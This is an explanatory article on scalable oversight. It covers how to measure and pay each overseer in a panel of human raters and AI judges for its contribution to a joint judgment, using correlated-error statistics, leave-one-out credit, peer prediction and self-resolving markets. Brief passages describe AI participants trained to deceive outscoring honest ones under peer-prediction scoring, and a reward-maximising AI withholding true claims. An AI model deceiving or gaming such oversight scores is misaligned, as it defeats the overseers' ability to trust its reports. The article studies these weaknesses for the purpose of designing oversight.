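# Rewarding individual overseers for what they add to a joint judgment

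## Why an overseer's accuracy and contribution differ

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that researchers use. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the phrase for the problem of training a model well with limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs.

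Many proposals assign several overseers to the same piece of work. An overseer may be a paid human rater, an AI judge, an AI critic that comments on an answer, or an AI debater that argues against another. The overseers whose outputs go into one judgment on the same items form a panel. The aggregator is the rule or model that combines their outputs into that judgment, such as a mean or a majority vote.

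*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of this kind at Google DeepMind, which judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was factually accurate. The researchers recruited 475 people online, who gave about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence, and built an AI rater that searched the web for evidence. More careful human raters had already provided reference labels, the answers that count as correct in scoring the panel. Personal accuracy, meaning how often an overseer's own judgment matches those labels, averaged 75.1% for the people and was 87.7% for the AI rater. A majority vote among the people was 80.6% accurate.

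Despite those figures, the people could still improve the joint judgment, because the AI rater was weak where its own confidence was low. The researchers tried an aggregator that used the AI's rating when its confidence exceeded 0.62 and the human majority vote otherwise. On the 280 sentences left to the people, they got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, although the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little. An overseer's marginal contribution is the change in a panel's score from including that overseer. Here the people, though less accurate overall, contributed 1.6 points, but a bonus for beating the AI's individual accuracy would have paid them nothing.

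### Which errors a mean removes

Suppose the overseers give numerical marks and the aggregator takes their simple mean. Each mark is the reference answer plus an error. Part of that error may be shared by all the overseers, for instance because they all read the same misleading web page, and the rest is specific to each overseer. The individual errors raise some marks and lower others, so they partly cancel in the mean. Averaging does not reduce the shared error, however many overseers there are.

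If each of n overseers has error variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of the mean is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.4, an infinitely large panel still has 40% of the error variance of a single member.

An identity published by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby in 1994 makes the role of disagreement exact. Write y for the reference answer, rᵢ for the mark from overseer i, and m for the mean mark. Then, on any single item,

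(m − y)² = average of (rᵢ − y)² − average of (rᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the overseers' mean mark equals their average squared error minus the average squared distance of their marks from the mean. If three overseers give marks of 5, 6 and 10 to an answer that deserves a 6, the mean is 7 and its squared error is 1. The overseers' own squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average 5.67, and the average squared distance of their marks from the mean is 4.67.

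The proof is to write rᵢ − y as (rᵢ − m) + (m − y), square it, and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof for a weighted mean, where the same weights appear in both averages.

The identity guarantees that the mean never does worse than its average member, but the mean can easily do worse than its best one. In the example, the overseer who gave a 6 was exactly right and the panel was not. Disagreement is also not valuable in itself, because someone who marks at random increases both the spread and the average error.

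Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the identity holds only for squared error and an arithmetic mean, although people often cite it as the reason every kind of ensemble works. They derive counterparts for several other error measures, each with its own matching way of combining predictions. Majority votes scored as right or wrong have no such formula, because there the effect of disagreement depends on the correct labels. For example, a two-to-one split among three voters gives the correct verdict despite one error if the two are right, but wastes a correct vote if they are wrong.

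### Three raters

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, mark the same answers. All are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. A and B each have error variance 1, and the covariance between their errors is 0.9, so they make nearly the same errors. C is less accurate, with error variance 1.5, but C's errors are uncorrelated with A's and B's. The aggregator takes the simple mean of the three marks.

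Any subset of the overseers is a coalition. To get the mean squared error of a coalition's mean, add up its members' variances, add twice the covariance of each pair, and divide by the square of the number of members:

- A with B: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.950
- A with C, or B with C: (1 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.625
- all three: (1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 × 0.9) / 9 = 0.589

The identity shows where the differences come from.

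| Coalition | Members' average squared error | Spread around the mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| C alone | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| A and B | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1.250 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A, B and C | 1.167 | 0.578 | 0.589 |

A designer who hires by individual accuracy picks A and then B, and adding B reduces the error only from 1.000 to 0.950. Adding C instead would have reduced it to 0.625. Removing A or B from the full panel raises the error from 0.589 to only 0.625, while removing C, the least accurate rater, raises it to 0.950. How much more C should earn than A or B depends on the credit rule.

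The result does not depend on C's error variance being exactly 1.5. Removing C raises the error of the simple mean more than removing A or B does until C's error variance reaches 2.8, and adding C to A and B lowers the error up to a variance of 4.75. Beyond that, adding C makes the simple mean less accurate because C's noise outweighs the benefit of C's independence.

AI forecasting provides a close real counterpart. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 113 yes-or-no questions about future events and scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among them. xAI's Grok 4 came third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest member of the best team to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best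 team without GPT-5 scored less than 0.1 points lower, as did the best team without Gemini 3 Pro, because those two models made much the same predictions. The researchers treat this ranking as solid and the sizes of the losses as rough. However, they chose the team and measured the losses on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals, so even the ranking is somewhat uncertain.

### Nine judges, about two votes

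A and B are extremely correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among real AI judges, using nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 human annotators, and the majority label served as the reference.

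For each judge Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, then correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391. To turn that into something readable, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent judges, each as accurate as the real ones, whose mean would have the same error variance as the actual panel. It follows from the variance formula above. For nine judges it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. For A and B it is 1.05, which is why adding B helped so little. As n grows, it levels off at 1/ρ, here about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise it to three. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had made the general point four decades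 earlier that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

Kohli also simulated what a majority vote would achieve if the same nine judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
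| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel roughly ties with its best member on the first dataset and loses to it on the other two. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Pat Verga and colleagues that panels of small models do well. As Kohli points out, they compared panels with the average judge, and the squared-error identity also guarantees only that a panel beats its average member. A designer needs reference labels to find the best judge, and may not have them.

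Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference labels. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the MNLI items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. But 36 of those 51 came from the third of items on which the human annotators disagreed most, where the "correct" answer can be the choice of only a narrow majority. The labels cannot explain all of the correlation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

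Accuracy and contribution differ in this panel much as they do for A and C. Gemini 2.5 Pro made slightly fewer errors than Llama 4 Scout (32.4% against 33.2%), but removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, while removing Scout lowered it by 0.1. Gemini's errors closely tracked those of Claude and GPT-4o. Scout's did not track Gemini's, and removing Scout reduced the panel's effective votes more than removing any other judge. These differences are small on 1,000 items. The interval for Gemini's effect runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points, and Scout's effect is a single item. Accuracy still mattered, since the two most accurate judges were among the only three whose removal lowered the panel's accuracy.

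In September 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim repeated the measurement in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* on a task closer to AI training, picking the better of two responses. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), each given two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

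Stronger models did not help with this. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues then added five open-weight judges, about 66% accurate, to six frontier judges averaging 89%. Majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. These gains may not be entirely like C joining A and B, because the study counted ties as errors, and six judges can tie but eleven cannot. Ties made up as much as 5% of pairs, so breaking them by coin toss might have raised the six judges' accuracy by up to 2.5 points. That could account for the first gain, but probably not all of the second.

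A panel with few effective votes can still do better than each of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judge configurations at Amazon to check product data. The configurations' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes, yet their majority vote did better than every single configuration. The reference labels favour the panel, because the team accepted most of them without human review when the panel agreed with the original label. Still, effective votes measure redundancy, which doesn't determine whether the best member beats the group. When Hossain and colleagues made one subgroup of judges fail together, the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority's decisions became less reliable.

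### People beside AI raters

If AI judges share their errors, human raters are the obvious candidates for overseers who improve a joint judgment despite being less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI oversight. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have scored 78.0%.

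Nobody has that knowledge in advance, and the aggregators Shi and colleagues tried did not supply it. Over 260 configurations, even the routing rule that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, on a set where people were right and the AI wrong for only 8.9% of items. Independent errors make it possible for an overseer to contribute, but whether they do depends on the aggregator, so an overseer's marginal contribution is always relative to a particular panel and aggregation rule.

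Shi and colleagues also found that personal accuracy and potential contribution moved in opposite directions. When Gemini broke the task into parts for the raters and suggested answers, the human committees' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison is observational, so Gemini's help may not be the whole cause. Still, a bonus for accuracy would have risen while the raters became less useful as a check on the model.

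### Experts who can only rule things out

An overseer who cannot answer a question may still have something to contribute. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, ICLR 2026) starts from the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can rule out heart disease.

The protocol assumes a multiple-choice question with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, someone picks a specialist at random and asks them only whether their option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary label, which is an option known to be wrong.

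Such labels are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is. A correct answer never coincides with an option that a specialist has ruled out. A wrong answer does so once in K − 1 times on average, because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. If q is the share of items on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

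(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, the accuracy is 70%. Using q itself would badly overstate the accuracy, so here too the aggregator has to fit the kind of overseer.

Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's true accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is just under four. With sixteen options and 20% accuracy, it is 71. Accuracy was about that low on a Japanese dataset of company reports with sixteen industries, and the estimates from complementary labels alone were too scattered to use.

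The method did much better on MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions. With 300 complementary labels, it estimated GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.7%, the same as the full answer key gave. The standard deviation was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. However, Yin and colleagues simulated the medical specialists by generating their replies from the known answers, so the specialists never made mistakes. They acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields overlap. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options.

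Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, and a cardiologist and two other specialists can each rule out a different one. A scheme that rewarded naming the right disease would give the cardiologist almost nothing, because the cardiologist can only rule one out. Rewarding the cardiologist's contribution is hard because its size depends on who else has reported. Ruling out one disease settles the diagnosis if the other two specialists have ruled out theirs, but leaves three candidates if they are absent.

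## Deciding how the panel's judgment is scored

The cardiologist's contribution depends on who else has reported, so measuring it requires a score for every panel that could have met, as well as for the one that did. The value function v assigns any coalition S a score v(S) for the joint judgment that S would have reached. Every marginal contribution is a difference between two of these scores, so errors in v carry over into people's pay.

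To compute v(S), the designer takes the outputs of S's members on a fixed set of items, runs the aggregator on those outputs alone, and scores the result against the reference labels. If the overseers worked separately, they don't have to do any new work. The calculation is harder when overseers respond to one another, as debaters do, because nobody knows what the rest would have said if someone had been absent.

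### The aggregator

Suppose A, B and C now give yes-or-no verdicts, and yes and no are correct equally often. A and B always vote alike and are right on 70% of items. C knows the answer on 30% of items, regardless of whether A and B are right, and guesses on the rest, so it is right on 65%. One aggregator takes a majority vote and settles ties by coin toss. The other averages the three overseers' probabilities and picks the answer above 50%. A and B put 70% on the answer they favour, while C puts 100% on the correct answer when it knows it and 50% on each answer otherwise.

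| Panel | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 70% |
| B and C | 67.5% | 79% |
| A, B and C | 70% | 79% |

Because A duplicates B, C can never change the verdict under majority voting and adds nothing to the full panel. A is still worth 2.5 points, because A's vote stops C's guesses from tying with B's better judgment. If the panel averages probabilities instead, C is worth 9 points and A is worth nothing.

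The value function should therefore use the same aggregator that the panel uses for its real decisions. Rewarding C for 9 points when the panel decides by majority vote would reward an improvement that doesn't appear in the panel's decisions. If C scores zero under majority voting, that may also be a better reason to change the aggregator than to dismiss C.

### The scoring rule

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the panel's probability falls. The squared gap between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, also reflects the panel's confidence. Adding C to A and B reduces the average squared gap from 0.210 to 0.178. But on the items where C has no idea, it rises slightly, from 0.210 to 0.214, because C's 50% lowers a sensible 70% to 63%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this increase, because the panel stays on the same side of 50%.

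For probabilities, the designer needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe. Paying people the probability they put on the right answer is not proper, because someone who is 70% sure expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from claiming to be certain. Squared error is proper, and the same person expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Another common proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.

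### Items, reference labels and the empty panel

The choice of items can change an overseer's credit severalfold. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking panel, the human raters added 1.6 points overall but 10.8 points on the sentences where the AI was unsure. A designer who scores the panel only on easy items will conclude that the people are useless. (The choice of validation set steers influence scores in much the same way.)

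Errors in the reference labels do more damage when some of the overseers share them. In the earlier example of three raters who give numerical marks, the errors of A and B might have a common part with variance 0.9 from one misleading source. If whoever wrote the reference labels relied on the same source, the labels contain the same error, and the common part cancels out of A's and B's measured errors. Their mean then appears to have an error of only 0.05, and adding C appears to raise it to 0.289. Adding C actually lowers the error measured against the truth, so the scheme would penalize C for being independent.

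Finally, the designer has to decide what score to give an empty panel. A natural choice is the score for whatever would happen without oversight, such as accepting the AI's answer unchecked or giving every answer the average mark. If the marks that the answers deserve have a variance of 2, giving every answer the average mark has a mean squared error of 2, and each coalition's value can be the amount by which it reduces that error.

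| Coalition | Squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2.000 | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| C alone | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| A and B | 0.950 | 1.050 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| A, B and C | 0.589 | 1.411 |

If the default were better, with an error of 1.5, C alone would be worth nothing and the full panel would be worth 0.911. An overseer would still add the same amount to a panel that already has members. The choice of default therefore affects only credit rules that also count what each overseer would achieve alone.

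### Paying for agreement instead

Companies that buy labels usually use the simpler method of checking each annotator against known answers, an expert or other annotators. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this for preference labels, where an annotator says which of two AI responses is better. They explain that annotators' pay can't be based on the finished model's performance because nobody can trace that performance back to one person. Training mixes each annotator's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data.

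In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Checking labels against an expert's reveals η only slowly, because careful people disagree about preferences. If people, including the expert, split 70 to 30 on a typical pair of responses, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real datasets, telling good annotators from careless ones would take roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per person, even with the best possible statistical test. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is so much checking that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

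One proposal is to show annotators some items twice. If careful annotators contradict themselves on 1% of repeats, someone who is careful on only 80% of items gives the same label twice about 89% of the time, compared with 99% for someone who is always careful. That gap is far easier to detect than the gap in their agreement with the expert, which is 56.4% against 58%. However, the calculation assumes that careless annotators answer at random, and one who always picks the longer response would pass every repeat.

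Liu and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the checks. One contract adds a fixed bonus to the base salary if at least a set number of the n checked items pass. The other pays in proportion to the share that pass. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw quality directly, because annotators dislike risk and want compensation for the chance that an unlucky sample costs them money. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay, and no contract improves on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates come from proofs and simulations rather than trials with paid annotators.

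Proportional pay is therefore the better default for rewarding care, but it does not reward overseers for what they add to the joint judgment. A and B would each earn full pay for giving nearly the same opinion, and C would earn less than either.

### When nobody knows the answer

Scalable oversight is mostly about items that nobody can mark with confidence, so the reference labels have to come from somewhere else.

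A designer can hide items with known answers among the ordinary work. They need to be hidden because, as *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) points out, testing reviewers beforehand does not ensure that they stay honest afterwards. A more serious problem is that the designer can only use questions that somebody has managed to answer. If Shi and colleagues had tested their human committees only on questions that Gemini could answer, they would have seen the benefit of its help and missed the harm.

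Delayed expert audits can cover harder items, since an expert can spend a day on something a rater judged in five minutes. They are also more practical for measuring contributions than the figures of 100 to 500 labels per person suggest, because all the overseers judged the same items and each audited item helps to score every coalition. But the differences between coalitions are small, and Kohli measured them only roughly even with 1,000 labelled items.

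For forecasts, the designer can wait for the outcome and score the panel against it. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained on questions from the betting site Polymarket that had already been resolved. The researchers gave the model only information from before each outcome, had it produce several forecasts, and used the outcomes to tell better forecasts from worse. Its predictions improved on later questions. Known outcomes are the cleanest source of labels, but no scheduled event will settle whether a proof is valid or a summary is fair.

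Failing all of these, the only material left is the overseers' reports themselves.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

If two raters are paid whenever they agree, they can collect every payment by calling everything sound. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to make honest reports pay better than that strategy. Early versions either needed past data on how raters' reports relate to one another or asked each rater to predict what the others would say. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a rule for yes-or-no judgments that needs only the reports, as long as each rater judges several items.

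The rule compares a rater with a randomly assigned peer on one shared item. Let f be the share of the rater's other items that the rater called sound, and g the same share for the peer, taken from different items. The payment is

(1 if they agree, otherwise 0) − [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)].

The bracketed term is how often the two would agree if each judged at random, calling items sound at their usual rate. Suppose the rater called three of four other items sound and the peer called two of four sound. The bracketed term is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the rater gains 0.5 for agreeing and loses 0.5 for disagreeing.

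Suppose the rater calls every item sound. Then f is 1 and the bracket equals g. The peer calls the shared item sound with frequency g, so the expected payment is zero. If the peer also calls every item sound, the two always agree, the bracket is 1, and the payment is exactly zero. A rater who answers at random agrees with the peer at a rate equal to the bracket, and so also earns nothing on average.

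Honest work does pay. If half the items are sound and both raters are right 80% of the time, independently, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Chance accounts for 50%, which leaves 0.18 per item. In general, two raters who are each right with probability p expect

2 × (2p − 1)² × (share of sound items) × (share of faulty items).

When 90% of items are sound, the same raters earn only 0.065, so the designer has to make the payments much larger for checking to be worth the effort. Faults are often rare in the work that most needs checking.

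Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium (nobody gains by deviating alone) and that no other equilibrium rewards raters more. Raters would earn just as much if they all reported the opposite of what they saw, but a small chance that a trusted rater judges each item is enough to rule this out.

The calculation depends on raters making their mistakes independently. In the earlier yes-or-no panel, A and B always agree, so each earns 0.50 per item when the scheme pairs them. A and C agree on 56% of items, so that pairing pays each of them 0.06. With random pairing, A and B average 0.28 and C gets 0.06. Yet if the panel averages probabilities, it loses nothing when A is removed and 9 points when C is removed. The scheme pays A more than C even though C contributes more, because peer prediction cannot distinguish raters who agree because they are right from raters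 who agree because the same source misled them.

It also penalises C for being right when A and B are both wrong, which is the most valuable thing an overseer can do. C disagrees with either possible peer and so loses 0.5.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended the idea to free-form answers. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability.

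Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy, and then on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer-prediction score. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge restored less. Peer-prediction scoring took 20 to 80 GPU hours for 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for an ordinary judge.

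The scores' correlation with accuracy varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It also varied with the choice of expert. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some labels.

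Shared error remains a danger. In a test with four participants, a single deceiver scored below the honest ones, but when two or three deceived, the deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher against two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. The method has more promise than the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule for handling lone dissent. As Qiu and colleagues note, someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistake that others will make, so a correct answer may help to predict the wrong ones. Whether the dissenter gets credit then depends on whether the expert can draw that inference.

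Peer prediction is therefore better at discouraging laziness than at measuring contribution. A designer could use it to set routine pay, but a value function still needs labels whose errors are independent of the panel's.

### Markets that settle on a later report

A different approach lets overseers report in sequence and treats the last report as the reference. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed such a market. Each participant sees all earlier reports and gives a probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the previous report was q′, a participant's own report is q and the final one is r, the participant receives

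r × log(q/q′) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

Someone who moves the probability from 50% to 70% earns 0.25 if the market closes at 90% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. Repeating the previous report earns nothing. The last few participants get a flat fee because they are close enough to the end to sway the report that would determine their pay.

This comes much closer to rewarding contribution. If A has already reported, B earns almost nothing for saying the same thing, and a lone dissenter profits if later participants come to agree. But if B had gone first, B would have received A's reward. The honesty proof also assumes that participants start from the same prior beliefs and that their private information is independent given the truth. AI judges with correlated errors violate the second assumption, and a late participant who shares A's mistake will confirm that mistake. Srinivasan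 and colleagues call for empirical tests.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, classes this design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market. It casts doubt on ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, because no outside value anchors that price. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled this way and correctly predicted 75% of them. However, its traders had expected it to settle on the actual replication results, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how traders would behave if they knew it would settle on the closing price.

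Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show why the delay matters when overseers supply arguments. If one fact raises the estimated chance of an event from 10% to 40% and a second lowers it to 20%, an adviser paid for the immediate change earns more by withholding the second fact, so this kind of pay rewards persuasion. Their mechanism waits until all the messages are in, then values each one in light of everything known. With logarithmic scoring, the first fact then loses 0.05 and the second gains 0.09. They concede that the mechanism can still fail when a true claim is expensive to defend. If a cheap rebuttal would defeat the claim and answering the rebuttal costs 100 times what the claim is worth, an AI that maximises its reward will not make the claim.

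Settling on evidence is another way to avoid relying on anyone's final opinion. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders bet and can also submit test questions with answers. Once enough questions have arrived, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits what traders can gain by withholding questions that hurt their bet, but it also makes the result less informative. If one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and another 60%, a setting that gives the better model an 88% chance of winning leaves traders more to gain from withholding questions than one that gives it a 55% chance. Collecting more questions eases the trade-off, since each trader's share of the evidence shrinks. Someone still has to check the submitted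 answers. In this proposal an AI judge does so, and traders can challenge its verdicts by staking money.

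## Leave-one-out credit

Once a designer has a value function, the simplest credit rule needs only one more subtraction. Leave-one-out credit is the full panel's score minus its score with one overseer removed. If N is the full panel and i is the overseer,

credit of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

For n overseers this takes n + 1 runs of the aggregator (and, for debaters, a new debate without each speaker).

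In the example of three raters who give numerical marks, the full panel is worth 1.411. Without A it is worth 1.375, so A earns 0.036, and B earns the same. Without C it is worth 1.050, so C earns 0.361, ten times as much as either A or B, who are both more accurate.

The rule is useful for setting pay because, if the overseers work separately, C can earn more only by raising the full panel's score. The score of A and B alone depends only on what they reported, so C cannot change it.

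### Credits that do not add up

The three credits sum to 0.433, less than a third of the panel's value. Most of the missing value comes from the overlap between A and B. Removing either one lowers the panel's value by 0.036 because the other remains, but removing both leaves only C and lowers it by 0.911.

When raters are perfect duplicates, their credit can fall to zero. In the yes-or-no panel that averages probabilities, A and B are duplicates, so both get zero credit. Dismissing both raters because of these zeros would leave only C and cut accuracy from 79% to 65%. Dismissing only A and then recalculating is safe, because B's credit rises from zero to 14 points.

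Leave-one-out credit is thus a good guide to which single overseer a panel can spare, but a poor way to divide a budget. If A and B are paid only their credits, both have a reason to quit. (Shapley values do pay duplicates, which creates problems of its own.)

### Own errors and shared errors

Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, worked out what determines the credit when the aggregator is a simple mean and the score is squared error. Their result can be written as

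credit of i = [(2n − 1) × R − s² − 2(n − 1) × c] / n².

Here R is the mean squared error of the other overseers' mean, s² is i's own mean squared error, and c is the average product of i's error and the error of the others' mean. For C, R is 0.950, s² is 1.5 and c is zero, which gives (5 × 0.950 − 1.5)/9 = 0.361. For A, R is 0.625, because B and C do well without A, s² is 1, and c is 0.45, because A and B make similar errors. That gives (5 × 0.625 − 1 − 4 × 0.45)/9 = 0.036.

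If an overseer's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from everyone else's, c is negative and the credit rises, sometimes enough to outweigh differences in accuracy. One of Kim and colleagues' simulations has a forecaster who is 1 too low on average, another who is 0.5 too low, and a third whose bias varies. If the third is 1.5 too high, the biases cancel exactly. The credits are then 0.25, 0.06 and 0.56, so the least accurate forecaster earns the most and the most accurate earns the least. These credits correctly measure how much each forecaster improves the mean, but they are awkward as pay because the third forecaster profits from an error that is useful only while the others keep making theirs.

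Something similar happened with real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. For the week ending on Christmas Day 2021 in Massachusetts, the least accurate of nine models contributed the most, because it alone predicted too many deaths. Over the whole of 2021, however, the more accurate models tended to contribute more.

Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with ten models across all 50 states and 109 weeks, with some exceptions. The fourth most accurate model had a credit of −0.21, while the seventh had +0.21. Half the credits were negative and the ten summed to −0.37, so nobody could have split a budget in proportion to them. Some of this may be because the researchers gave missing forecasts the worst score for the task. *modelimportance* (2026) describes an R package that calculates contribution scores for other forecasting panels.

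### Weighting forecasters by contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether past contributions can improve a crowd's later forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, they scored the crowd as

100 − 100 × (outcome − average probability)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0. A crowd that always says 50% scores 75. A forecaster's contribution is their leave-one-out credit, averaged over the events the person answered. The contribution-weighted model drops everyone whose contribution is negative. It then averages the remaining forecasts, with weights proportional to contributions.

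The data came from a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 events in fields such as politics, business and military affairs. Budescu and Chen calculated contributions only for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, since a shorter record could easily look good by luck. They held out one event at a time, set the weights using the others, and scored the weighted forecast on the held-out event.

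| Forecasts combined | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.73 |
| All 420, weighted by personal accuracy | 77.35 |

About 220 people were positive contributors. Choosing them accounted for 60% of the gain over equal weights, and weighting them accounted for the rest.

The gain was much smaller under logarithmic scoring, where contribution weights scored 87.17 and equal weights 86.18. The 11-point gap between contribution weights and accuracy weights probably overstates the advantage of weighting by contribution. Weighting people by accuracy did six points worse than ignoring accuracy, which is odd and did not happen in a later forecasting tournament.

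Budescu and Chen then tried the model on 90 new events, updating the weights as each event was resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.90 against 83.56 for equal weights and did better on 71 of the 90 events. Their advantage was about seven points in politics and military affairs and almost nothing in business. In economics they did worse, scoring 78.59 against 83.73, but on only 16 events.

A second study used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. Each forecaster assigned probabilities to seven ranges for inflation or economic growth. Spreading the probabilities evenly would have scored about 57.15. For inflation, contribution weights raised the group's score from 57.86 to 60.97. For growth, they raised it from 53.39 to 54.48, still below the score for an even spread.

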